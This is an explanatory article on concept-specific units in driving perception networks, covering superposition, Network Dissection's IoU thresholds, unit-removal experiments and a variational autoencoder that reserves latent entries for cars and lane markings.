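# Concept-specific units in driving perception networks: how they arise, how few suffice and how they are tested

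## Hidden units, concepts and driving networks

A concept-specific unit is a hidden unit in a neural network whose output rises mainly when one nameable thing, such as a car or a lane marking, appears in the input. In networks that process road scenes, some of these units arise during training without anyone intending it, and others arise because researchers designed the training to produce them. They interest engineers because they provide a way to inspect the inside of a system when otherwise only its final output is visible. How much an engineer can learn from inspecting them depends on what "a car unit" means, and people use the phrase for several different things.

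### From camera image to driving plan

A driving perception network turns sensor data, most often a camera image, into a description of the scene. In *detection*, it draws a box around each object and attaches a class, such as "car", and a confidence score. In *segmentation*, it labels every pixel to produce a mask, an image that marks which pixels belong to the lane lines, for instance. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RMT-PPAD*, built a network that does both on BDD100K, a public collection of road images. In one pass, it outputs the object boxes, a mask of the drivable area and a mask of the lane lines.

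The three outputs can share most of the computation. *AurigaNet* (Ghasemzadeh and Dehghani, 2026) describes a network with a common front part and a separate branch for each task. As the image moves through the front part, its resolution falls and the number of channels (parallel maps of the scene, each from a different filter) grows. The lane branch then builds a higher-resolution map, in which each value is the probability that a lane line covers that spot.

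In a conventional self-driving system, perception passes its description of the scene to other modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual order. Perception finds the objects, the drivable area and the positions and velocities of other road users. Prediction forecasts where those road users will be over the next several seconds. Planning then picks a path, and control turns it into steering, throttle and braking. An engineer can check whether the system registered the car ahead by looking at the bounding boxes that perception outputs.

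An end-to-end driving model may not output object boxes that one can inspect. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls any learned system end-to-end if its training aims at a driving action, a trajectory or a motion plan. The paper explicitly includes UniAD, which keeps detection, tracking, mapping and prediction inside the network and organises them around the final plan, so one can still inspect its perception outputs. The definition also covers models that produce an action directly. Conditional imitation learning, an example in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), maps an image, some measurements and a command such as "turn left" to an action. In such a model, any trace of "car" exists only in the hidden units, so a result about units in a pure perception network may not hold there.

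### Units, activations and latent vectors

A *unit* is one channel of a convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across the image), or one entry of a hidden vector. Its *activation* is the number it produces for a given input. A convolutional unit produces a grid of numbers, one for each location, called its *activation map*. A *concept* here is something a person can name and label in an image.

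Hidden vectors are easiest to picture in a network that compresses its input. In *On the Road with 16 Neurons*, Plebe and Da Lio (2020) use an *encoder* with four convolutional and two fully connected layers to reduce colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers each, to a *latent vector* of 128 numbers. A *decoder* then expands this vector back into an image. The encoder and decoder form an *autoencoder*, which learns by reducing the difference between its input and output images. The images need no labels because each is its own target. Training therefore leads the latent vector to hold the information needed to redraw the road, but it doesn't fix which entry holds what.

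### Three ways to store a car

In the simplest arrangement, one unit represents one concept. For example, a car unit's activation is high when a car is present and near zero otherwise, so an observer needs to read only one number to tell which is the case.

A concept can also occupy a small group of units. Plebe and Da Lio's second network reserves 16 of its 128 latent entries for cars and another 16 for lanes. An extra decoder receives only the 16 car entries and must produce the car mask from them. The entries only have to suffice together, so no single entry needs a meaning of its own. Groups also form without being reserved. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a study of general image networks, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) note that a concept which emerges in training often aligns with a combination of several hidden units.

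The third arrangement spreads "car" over many units, perhaps the whole layer, as a *direction*, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases in the units' activations. An observer detects this pattern with a weighted sum of the activations, and researchers call the set of weights a concept vector. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022) think that networks generally store concepts this way. Their main reason is that a typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of the layer before it, so a concept stored as a direction is available to the next layer in a single step.

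These arrangements lie on a continuum. A single unit is a direction with all its weight on one unit, and a group can be a direction with its weight on a few units. A group can also be more than a direction if the decoder that reads it is nonlinear. The arrangements differ in how many units someone has to monitor and how likely those units are to also respond to other things.

### Three concepts in two units

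Suppose a layer with two units must store three concepts: car, lane marking and pedestrian. It can represent each concept as an arrow of length 1 in the plane of the two units, with 120 degrees between neighbours. The arrow for car points to (1, 0), the one for lane marking to (−0.5, 0.87) and the one for pedestrian to (−0.5, −0.87). When several concepts are present, their arrows add.

Reading a concept back means multiplying each unit's activation by the matching coordinate of the concept's arrow, adding the two products, and replacing a negative result with zero. The last step is the ReLU, a common activation function in neural networks.

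| In the scene | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Read-out: car | Read-out: lane marking | Read-out: pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane marking | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car and lane marking | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one concept in the scene, the read-out is perfect. A car alone gives raw scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the two negative scores to zero. With two concepts, each is read out at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel and the read-out is the same as for an empty street.

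This is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. It makes the units *polysemantic*, meaning that a unit responds to several unrelated concepts. Unit 2's activation rises for lane markings and falls for pedestrians. Unit 1's highest activations all come from cars, so anyone who looked only at those would label it a car unit and miss that its activation also changes for lane markings and pedestrians. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, many units similarly had one primary concept behind their strongest activations and a mixture behind the weaker ones.

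Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress synthetic concepts into a narrow layer and reconstruct them, varying how often each concept was absent. With five concepts and two dimensions, when every concept was always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% absence it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare concepts, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. By their measure, each concept then gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, of a dimension, so the three together fill the two available dimensions. Storing more concepts than dimensions requires the ReLU, because without it the interference from extra concepts always outweighs the benefit of storing them.

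The example is artificial in that its two units have no activation function of their own. Rotating all three arrows by the same angle would change the activations of units 1 and 2 but leave every read-out the same, so the choice of axes is arbitrary. In a convolutional layer, the activation function acts on each unit separately, which makes concepts more likely, though not certain, to line up with single units. When Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU on the hidden layer, many units came to represent one concept each. As the concepts became rarer, more units became polysemantic, and both kinds of unit could exist in the same network.

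Cars and lane markings constantly appear in the same frame, and the triangle handles concepts that occur together badly. In the toy networks, such concepts tended to get perpendicular directions where there was room. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the related conclusion that rare concepts are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may require cleaner directions. A driving network might therefore keep "car" and "lane marking" fairly well separated and mix unusual things on the road together. However, the toy networks never processed road images, and Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

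A polysemantic unit does not prove that the layer had too few units for its concepts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which it treats as a possible cause of some polysemantic units. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a result by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed mathematically that random starting weights can produce polysemantic units even when units outnumber concepts. Widening a layer may therefore not eliminate them. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to separate the mixed concepts afterwards, using a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active entries from a larger dictionary.

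### Scoring a mask against the truth

Testing a claim that some units represent the concept "car" requires a score, and the usual scores come from segmentation. In an example grid of 6 by 6 pixels, a car covers eight pixels, in two rows of four. The network marks ten pixels as car, in two rows of five, but too far to the right. In the grid below, *h* is a hit, *m* a car pixel the network missed, and *f* a false alarm.

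```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
m  h  h  h  f  f
m  h  h  h  f  f
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
```

There are 6 hits, 2 misses and 4 false alarms.

- *Precision* is the share of marked pixels that are right: 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.60.
- *Recall* is the share of true car pixels that the network found: 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75.
- *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the area that the two masks share, divided by the area that either covers: 6 / (6 + 2 + 4) = 0.50.

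IoU counts both false positives and false negatives, so it can never exceed precision or recall. It also ignores the 24 background pixels that the network classified correctly. This is useful because plain pixel accuracy includes them, so the network scores 30 out of 36, or 83%, when a network that marked nothing would still score 78%.

IoU can be misleading for thin objects such as lane lines, and a lane IoU means little unless the label widths are known. Wang and colleagues found that earlier work on BDD100K had trained networks on lane lines 8 pixels wide but tested them against lines 2 pixels wide. A network that reproduced its training labels perfectly would have a recall of 1 but an IoU of only about 2/8, or 0.25, and a worse network that missed stretches of line could get a higher IoU. Wang and colleagues widened the test labels to match the training labels.

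The same formula works for a single unit. Zhou and colleagues enlarge a unit's activation map to the size of the image, keep only the locations with the highest activations, and compute the IoU between the remaining region and a human-labelled mask.

### What "a car unit" can mean

On a modest reading, the phrase means that an observer can tell from the units' activations whether a concept such as a car is present, or where it is. Engineers want this for monitoring and debugging, especially in an end-to-end model whose only output is a steering command. The activations can also serve as a compact summary for other components. Plebe and Da Lio, for example, predict future road scenes from latent vectors alone. By itself, though, the claim is weak, because a good enough decoder can also find the car in the raw pixels, which are not car units.

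A stronger claim, called *selectivity*, is that the units respond to little else. Cars appear alongside tarmac, shadows and lane markings, so a unit that tracks the shadow under a car may score well on ordinary images but also fire at the shadow of a bridge. An engineer who wires a warning to that unit will get false warnings. Selectivity also matters when adjusting a unit by hand. In the toy example, changing unit 2 alters the read-outs of both pedestrians and lane markings.

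A further claim is that the network uses the units to produce its output. A unit could track cars perfectly while every later layer gives it a weight of zero. Zhou and colleagues state that their score measures how well a unit matches a concept, not how much it helps the network tell images apart. Testing whether the network uses a unit requires an intervention, such as setting the unit to zero and checking whether the boxes or the planned path change. This claim is the most important one for a safety argument, because if the decision to brake does not depend on the car units, normal readings from them are no evidence that the vehicle will brake.

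A network can also use units that are not selective. Unit 2 responds to both lane markings and pedestrians, but the toy network could not tell them apart without it.

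## Concept detectors that appear without being trained for

A network can form a unit that detects an object nobody labelled. Much of the early evidence comes from scene classifiers, which assign a whole photograph to a category such as "street", "bedroom" or "ski resort". These networks were not built for driving, but researchers used them to work out how to score a unit against a concept and what happens when they remove a unit.

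### Lamps, people and buildings in a scene classifier

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a convolutional network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 scene categories, using labels that named the scene but not the objects in it. To see what the network relied on, they removed regions from correctly classified photographs one at a time, always choosing the region that mattered least to the score, until the network got the category wrong. The bed was still present in 87% of the reduced bedroom photographs, and the window in 21%.

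Zhou and colleagues then took the 60 images that most strongly activated each unit. To find which part of each image was responsible, they covered small patches at about 5,000 positions and recorded how the activation changed. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, named what the 60 regions had in common and marked the ones that didn't fit. Zhou and colleagues counted a label only if it fitted more than 75% of the images, and roughly 60% of the units in each layer met that threshold.

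In the last convolutional stage, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, and each of the six lamp units responded most strongly to a different type of lamp. The remaining 115 units detected no object. Zhou and colleagues left open whether training had not finished shaping these units or whether they represented textures and parts of objects. As in the toy example, the 60 top images don't show what a unit does at lower activations.

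### Network Dissection step by step

Human judgement is slow, and two workers may describe the same unit differently. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a score that a computer can calculate for every unit in a network. The paper introduced Broden, a collection of images labelled for about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. The network processes every image without further training, and each unit then goes through four steps.

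1. Collect the unit's activations at every location in every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed. With 10,000 images and a 13 by 13 activation map, that is 1.69 million activations, of which 8,450 lie above the threshold.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between grid points smoothly, and mark every pixel that reaches the threshold.
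3. Compute the IoU of the marked area with the mask of each concept, from totals over the whole collection and not image by image. The totals include only images with at least one label of the same category, such as "object" or "texture".
4. Call the unit a detector for the concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit takes the label of the highest.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has at least one detector. Each unit has one threshold for the whole collection, so it can be active over half of one photograph and nowhere in the next hundred.

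Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels against human judgments. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, human raters agreed on a meaning for 194 of 256 units. For those units, raters accepted the automatic label 71% of the time and a label written by another person 91% of the time. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there. Other researchers nevertheless adopted the procedure, and *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes it with the same two cut-offs, 0.5% and 0.04.

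### Rotating the units

A match between a unit and a concept might not mean much. A layer of 256 units also has countless directions that combine several units, and if most of those matched some concept too, there would be no reason to look at individual units in particular. Researchers at the time usually assumed that most did, because earlier researchers had found random combinations of units to be as meaningful as individual units.

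Bau and colleagues tested the assumption by applying a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, which made each new unit a weighted mix of all 256 old ones. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer can undo it, just as turning all three arrows in the toy example left every read-out the same. If concepts lay along most directions, the rotated layer should match about as many as the original, but it matched 80% fewer. Partial rotations caused smaller losses.

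In a longer paper on the method, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on a scene classifier and an object classifier, and the number of matched concepts fell in both. They also retrained the upper layers of a scene classifier on rotated activations. This classifier reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for a control retrained without the rotation.

Training tends to align concepts with single units, but a network can perform almost equally well without that alignment. For example, batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, raised one scene classifier's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but markedly reduced its number of concept detectors. Good driving is therefore no evidence that a driving network has a unit that detects cars.

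### Why no unit could pass as a road detector

The two cut-offs can exclude a unit that responds only to road. Suppose someone applies Network Dissection to a collection containing only driving images, in which road covers 30% of all pixels. By construction, a unit is active at about 0.5% of pixels. Even if all of those lie on road, the overlap is 0.5% of all pixels and the combined area is 30%, so the IoU is 0.005 / 0.30, or about 0.017, which is less than half the minimum required for a detector.

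The rule about which images enter the totals doesn't change this, because every image in such a collection has object labels. But in a mixed collection where only one image in ten was a road scene, road would cover 3% of all pixels and the ceiling would rise to about 0.17. This higher ceiling is why a standard test can find road detectors on Broden but not on driving footage.

The same arithmetic gives the maximum score a unit can reach for any given concept. It also gives the precision (the share of the unit's active area that lies on the concept) needed to score exactly 0.04.

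| Share of all pixels that the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Precision needed for an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 30% | 0.017 | out of reach |

A unit for a small object, such as a distant pedestrian, can pass with 92% of its active area outside the object, while a unit for an object that fills a tenth of the picture needs four fifths of its active area on the object. For road images, it would be better to set the activation threshold separately for each concept, or at least to report the highest possible score next to the actual one.

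### Removing units from a scene classifier

A matching mask doesn't show that the network uses the unit. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does, using a scene classifier with 365 categories and 512 units in its last convolutional layer. They first repeated the dissection, but counted a unit as active at its top 1% of locations and took the concept masks from a segmentation network instead of human labels. The new activation threshold would raise the ceiling for road from 0.017 to 0.033, still under the bar of 0.04. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

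For the removal test, they forced a unit's output to zero, left the rest of the network alone and did no retraining. They did this for each unit in turn and ranked the units by how much accuracy the network lost on one category, using training images for the ranking and fresh images for the results. The four most important units for "ski resort" were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing groups of units gave these accuracies:

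| Units in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort against other scenes (chance: 50%) | All 365 categories (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units left the network hardly able to recognise a ski resort, though it remained almost as good as before at everything else. When it had only those 20 units, it kept most of its ability to recognise ski resorts and lost nearly all the rest. Results were similar for the other categories. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a category reduced accuracy on it to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

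This is good evidence that the network uses these units to recognize scene categories, but not that it uses them for the concepts on their labels. Bau and colleagues picked the units by how much damage removing them caused, and the classifier has no output for "snow" that could get worse. A second experiment tested the labels more directly, using an image generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, in this case of churches. The researchers removed the 20 units that best matched trees, and the area of trees in 10,000 generated pictures fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Here the label did predict the effect, but almost half of the tree area survived, so other units must also help to draw trees. A generator also works in the opposite direction to a perception network, since its units help to create the picture.

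### Is 0.04 too low?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that single units represent concepts. He calls the IoU threshold of 0.04 surprisingly low and notes that the 2017 paper gives no reason for it. Even the best unit shown there has an IoU of only 0.30. In the network with the most detectors, about three quarters of the labelled concepts match no unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane". In his view, a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing the unit removes the concept's role in the prediction.

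The 0.04 threshold is too low for small concepts, which matter a great deal on a road. A unit that is wrong across 92% of its active area is not a detector in any ordinary sense. The usual defence is that the exact number doesn't matter. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed how many units counted as detectors but not which networks had more of them. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) keeps 0.04 for networks that read chest X-rays on the same grounds, since its purpose is to compare models. This is a fair reason to keep the threshold for ranking networks, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to connect a warning to one particular unit.

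However, the threshold is selective, since the rotated layers matched only a fifth as many concepts with the same threshold. A unit with a low IoU can also be a useful detector. One unit in the 2020 scene classifier matched airplanes with an IoU of only 9.0%, yet a simple cut-off on its highest activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Bau and colleagues tested this on object photographs from ImageNet, which the network had never seen. IoU is lower when a unit covers only part of an airplane, but that doesn't matter for deciding whether the picture contains one. The masks were also rough, because the segmentation network that drew them had an average IoU of just 23.4% on objects.

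Bau and colleagues warned in 2017 that a unit could score badly because it follows one concept that nobody labelled, so a score below 0.04 does not prove that a unit mixes several concepts. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) raise the same concern about directions that an algorithm finds without labels. They use Network Dissection to name these directions but call it a best-effort approach, because gaps in the annotations may lower the directions' scores. Real images have no complete list of concepts, but in a small artificial data set where they knew all three, each of their detectors reached an IoU of 1.0 on one concept and 0 on the other two.

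Having several units for one object, as with the 37 airplane units, is not necessarily a failure. The six lamp units from 2014 each responded to a different type of lamp, and the airplane units may be specialized in a similar way. However, an engineer has to find and monitor the whole group.

The requirement that the units play a role in the prediction is harder to meet. Freiesleben cites a 2018 experiment in which removing units lowered accuracy on the affected category by only about 8% on average, and he infers that removing all 37 airplane units would do little harm. The 2020 results make that inference doubtful, because they showed that a network relied on a group of 20 well-chosen units for most of its ability to recognize a scene category. These results still don't fully meet his standard. To meet it, an experiment would have to select units for their match with a concept, in a network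 whose output depends on that concept, and show that removing them eliminates exactly the part of the output that depends on it.

### Why a task produces some detectors and not others

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. A unit that is active for beds would help the network recognize bedrooms, hotel rooms and dormitories, so training may form one even though no label mentions beds. By this reasoning, a network should form units for things that help with its task, but not necessarily for things that are merely common.

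In 2014, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the number of units per object is better explained by how common the object is or by how useful it is for recognising scenes. Using a collection in which people had labelled every object, they counted how often each kind of object appeared and for how many scene categories it was the most informative clue. The number of units had a correlation of 0.54 with how common the object was and 0.84 with how informative it was. Usefulness fits clearly better, although these figures don't separate the causes cleanly because common and informative objects overlap.

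Comparisons between tasks support the same view. Bau and colleagues dissected networks of nearly identical design that had been trained on different tasks. One trained to add colour to greyscale images had almost no colour units. One trained to match pictures with sounds had some object detectors, perhaps because people and cars make recognisable noises. Most of these self-supervised networks, which learn from the data itself rather than from human labels, had many texture detectors and few object detectors, including one trained to predict the camera's own motion, probably the closest of these tasks to driving. Training on scene labels seems to produce object detectors more readily than training on these tasks does.

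Units can also change what they detect. Zhou and colleagues followed single units through training and found two that first detected road, before one became a detector for cars and the other for airplanes. When they retrained an object classifier on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their concept. Others changed, including a detector for white dogs that became one for waterfalls. A list of labelled units is therefore valid for one version of a network and needs checking again after each retraining.

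### What researchers saw in early driving networks

Training a network to drive should encourage it to develop units that detect lane edges and nearby vehicles, since both affect where the car should go. The early evidence from driving networks is mostly visual.

In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) trained a perception network on 484,815 images from a racing video game. The network outputs 13 numbers, which a simple hand-written controller uses to steer and brake. To see what the network's units had learned, they found the 100 images out of 21,100 that most activated each of the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer, and averaged each unit's 100 images into one picture. They printed a random handful of these averages, which varied with the car's heading and the positions of the lane markings and other cars.

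The network had to output those same quantities, as 13 numbers for the heading angle, the distances to lane markings and the distances to the cars ahead. Nobody gave it car masks or assigned concepts to units, so the units did arise by themselves, but the concepts came from the labels. Averaging the 100 images also favours units that respond to things in a fixed position, because anything that moves around blurs away. A unit that responded to cars anywhere in the picture might leave only a grey smear. Chen and colleagues gave no score for any unit, and each unit's picture left out the other 21,000 images.

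NVIDIA's PilotNet is a purer case, because steering was the only training signal for its early versions. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained it on camera images paired with the human driver's steering. The activation maps of its first two layers clearly showed the outline of the road for an image of an unpaved road, but mostly noise for an image of a forest. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to detect useful road features without receiving labels for them.

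Two images are weak evidence for that. Early layers in image networks tend to respond to edges and colours, and an edge filter would trace the border of a dirt road even if it had learned nothing specific to roads. The researchers did not run the simple check of comparing the maps with those of an untrained network. The training setup also limits which concepts the network was likely to learn. The researchers kept only footage in which the driver stayed in a lane, and the network's one output was how sharply to turn. A red traffic light affects neither lane keeping nor steering, so training was unlikely to produce a unit for it in this version. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later version that output lane boundaries and a path, so a lane unit in that version would not count as having appeared without being trained for.

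Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, tested what affected the output of a steering-only PilotNet. They averaged the activation maps within each layer, enlarged the top layer's average to fit the layer below, multiplied it by that layer's average, and repeated this down to the input image. The result highlights regions with strong activations at every level. In one example these were lane lines and the lower edges of cars, in another the parked cars along a road without painted lanes, and in a third the grass at the edge of the road. The method also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a type that they believed was absent from the training data.

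They then shifted the highlighted regions sideways, along with a 30-pixel margin around them, and left the rest of the image in place. Over 200 images, the steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much more than when they shifted only the background. So the network used those regions to steer. The pictures from DeepDriving can't establish this kind of reliance.

However, the experiment moves parts of the image without altering the units. Averaging the maps within each layer also hides what each unit contributed. The measured change in steering would be the same whether the position of a parked car reached the steering output through one car unit or through dozens of units that each respond weakly to dark horizontal edges.

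## Training chosen units to carry cars and lane markings

When a network forms a car unit by itself, engineers have to search for that unit and check it again after every retraining. They can avoid the search by deciding before training which units will represent cars. Plebe and Da Lio did this in their perception autoencoder, reserving 16 of its 128 latent entries for cars and 16 for lane markings and leaving the other 96 free. The autoencoder redraws the scene and marks the cars and lane markings in it, but doesn't steer or brake. A companion network forecasts the next few frames.

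Plebe and Da Lio describe an earlier network from Toyota and MIT with a latent vector of 25 entries, one of which its designers trained to match the steering angle. A single number can represent an angle but not the position and outline of every car in view, which is a good reason to reserve a group of entries.

### One encoder and three decoders

The network has three separate decoders. One reconstructs the colour image from all 128 entries of the latent vector. The other two produce the car mask and the lane mask, each from its own 16 entries, as a probability for every pixel. These two extra decoders raise the number of parameters from 18 million to 35 million.

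The car decoder has no other access to the image, so it can only draw a car in the right place if the 16 entries encode that place. During training, an error in the car mask leads to small corrections in the decoder's weights and, through the 16 entries, in the encoder's weights. Over many images, the encoder learns to encode the layout of the cars in those entries. Unlike the picture decoder, the two mask decoders need labels that mark every car pixel or lane pixel.

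The design draws on Antonio Damasio's neuroscientific theory of convergence-divergence zones, in which signals from many parts of the brain converge on a group of neurons that can also send signals back out to approximately recreate the original experience. The encoder corresponds to convergence and the decoders to divergence. Plebe (2021), in *Cognitively Guided Modeling of Visual Perception in Intelligent Vehicles*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, acknowledges that the analogy does not extend to the labels, because a brain has no correct answer to compare its own activity with.

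The thesis also gives a practical reason for the extra decoders. In an early test on simple computer-drawn roads, an autoencoder without them redrew the road and the landscape, but the cars almost completely disappeared. A small car covers few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the error. With the reserved entries, the car decoder marked the cars roughly, but the redrawn picture still missed some fast-changing details. The picture decoder also received the 16 car entries but apparently made little use of them.

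The 2020 paper gives the input size as 256 by 256 pixels, while the thesis gives 256 by 128 for the same design. *Cognitive-inspired Perceptual Model for Driving Automation*, a two-page summary by Plebe, Rosati Papini and Da Lio, also gives 256 by 128 and puts the compression at almost four orders of magnitude. But reducing 98,304 numbers to 128 is a factor of 768, or nearly three orders of magnitude.

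### The loss, term by term

Training reduces a single number, the *loss*, which here is a sum of four terms:

```
loss = picture error + car error + lane error + spread penalty
```

The *picture error* is the squared difference between the pixels of the redrawn image and those of the original. It depends on all 128 entries.

The *car error* and *lane error* compare each mask with its labels. The error at each pixel is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigned to the correct answer. A car pixel given a 0.9 probability of being a car adds 0.11, and one given 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most. Plebe and Da Lio multiply the errors by fixed factors because picture errors and mask errors have quite different ranges. The car and lane errors have the same factor.

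The *spread penalty* exists because the autoencoder is *variational*. Its encoder assigns each latent entry a bell curve, with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the decoders receive a random draw from that curve. The penalty, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far each curve is from a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. For one entry it is

```
½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)
```

An entry with μ = 0 and σ² = 1 adds no penalty to the loss, but if it has those values for every image, it carries no information. Moving the mean to 2 adds 2.0, while keeping the mean at 0 and narrowing the variance to 0.01 adds 1.8. Any information in the latent vector therefore increases the loss, and training keeps it only if it reduces the other errors by more. The penalty also organizes the latent vectors so that similar ones tend to give similar scenes. When Plebe and Da Lio decoded five evenly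 spaced points between the vectors of two road images, they got a gradual series of plausible roads.

At the start of training, the encoder's curves mean little, and a full penalty could push every entry to the standard curve before it had learned to carry anything. The penalty therefore begins with a small weight, *k*, which rises towards 1. After *b* batches of images the weight is

```
1 − (1 − k) κᵇ
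```

where κ is a constant slightly below 1. If *k* were 0.01 and κ were 0.999, for example, the weight would be 0.01 at the start, 0.64 after 1,000 batches and 0.99 after 5,000. Plebe and Da Lio took this technique from work on language models.

The mask errors need one more correction. If cars cover 1% of the pixels, a decoder that marks nothing is right 99% of the time. Plebe and Da Lio therefore weight car pixels and other pixels differently, using a number *P* that they calculate from the training labels:

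```
P = (average share of car pixels) ^ (1/4)
```

They chose the fourth root by trial. If 1% of pixels are car, *P* is about 0.32. On the usual reading, each car pixel counts with weight 1 − *P* and every other pixel with weight *P*, so the weights are 0.68 and 0.32, or about two to one. Without the root, they would be 0.99 and 0.01. Missing a car pixel would then add 99 times as much to the loss as an equally confident false alarm, and the decoder would probably mark far too much of the road as car. Lane markings have their own labels and so their own *P*.

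### What the loss leaves open

The mask errors train the 16 car entries to hold enough information to draw cars, but no loss term keeps information about cars out of the other 112 entries or information about other things out of the 16.

There is reason to expect some overlap. A red car and a white car of the same shape have the same mask, so colour doesn't help the car decoder. The picture decoder needs colour, and training may store it in the 96 free entries. An entry that tracks a patch of red paint at the lower left also indicates that a car is there. The spread penalty discourages storing the same fact twice, since the picture decoder can also read the car entries, but only mildly. It doesn't prevent training from using a car entry partly to store the brightness of the sky.

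An engineer who only wants to read off the cars can watch the 16 entries and ignore any copies of that information elsewhere in the latent vector. But setting those entries to zero may not remove every trace of cars, because a later network that reads all 128 entries could recover them from the rest. A simple test would be to train a new decoder to draw cars from the other 112 entries, and another to draw lane markings from the 16 car entries. Plebe and Da Lio do not report either test.

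Plebe exchanged the car and lane entries between two images and decoded the results. The two scenes swapped their cars and lane markings but kept their surroundings. The mask decoders receive only the swapped entries, so the masks had to change with them. Only the redrawn picture could have failed to show the swap, and the evidence that it did show it is one pair of images without a score.

### Adding time

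The video in these experiments has five frames per second, so most of a road scene changes little from one frame to the next. The first version of the network does not require the latent vectors of neighbouring frames to be similar or to change in a regular way. Plebe and Da Lio added such a requirement in a temporal version.

The second version encodes two consecutive frames. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, then predicts the latent vector of the third frame from the first two. The three decoders turn each of the three vectors into a picture, a car mask and a lane mask, and the loss compares these nine outputs with the real frames and their labels. For the third frame's outputs to be accurate, the encoder must represent cars and lane markings in a form whose next value is easy to predict. After training, the network runs on single images without the recurrent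 part, as the first version does.

| Frames scored | Cars, first version (IoU) | Cars, temporal version (IoU) | Lane markings, first version (IoU) | Lane markings, temporal version (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.783 | 0.831 | 0.649 | 0.716 |
| Freeway | 0.776 | 0.795 | 0.584 | 0.749 |
| Sunny | 0.774 | 0.808 | 0.628 | 0.697 |
| Dark or bad weather | 0.768 | 0.794 | 0.627 | 0.712 |
| All | 0.770 | 0.799 | 0.628 | 0.706 |

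The temporal version performs better in every row, and its advantage is by far the largest for lane markings on freeways. Poor lighting reduces performance only slightly in either version.

Plebe compares these scores with those of two ordinary segmentation networks, FCN-8 and U-Net. FCN-8 reached 0.756 for cars and 0.648 for lane markings, and U-Net reached 0.808 and 0.800. So 16 numbers are enough to draw cars nearly as well as U-Net does, but the lane markings are considerably worse. That gap is plausible because U-Net has shortcuts that carry fine detail from its early layers straight to its output. Such detail matters more for lane markings, since a thin line drawn two pixels too far to the left may miss its target altogether, while a car is compact enough to survive some blurring. Plebe points out that segmentation served only to organise the latent vector, which neither FCN-8 nor U-Net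 does.

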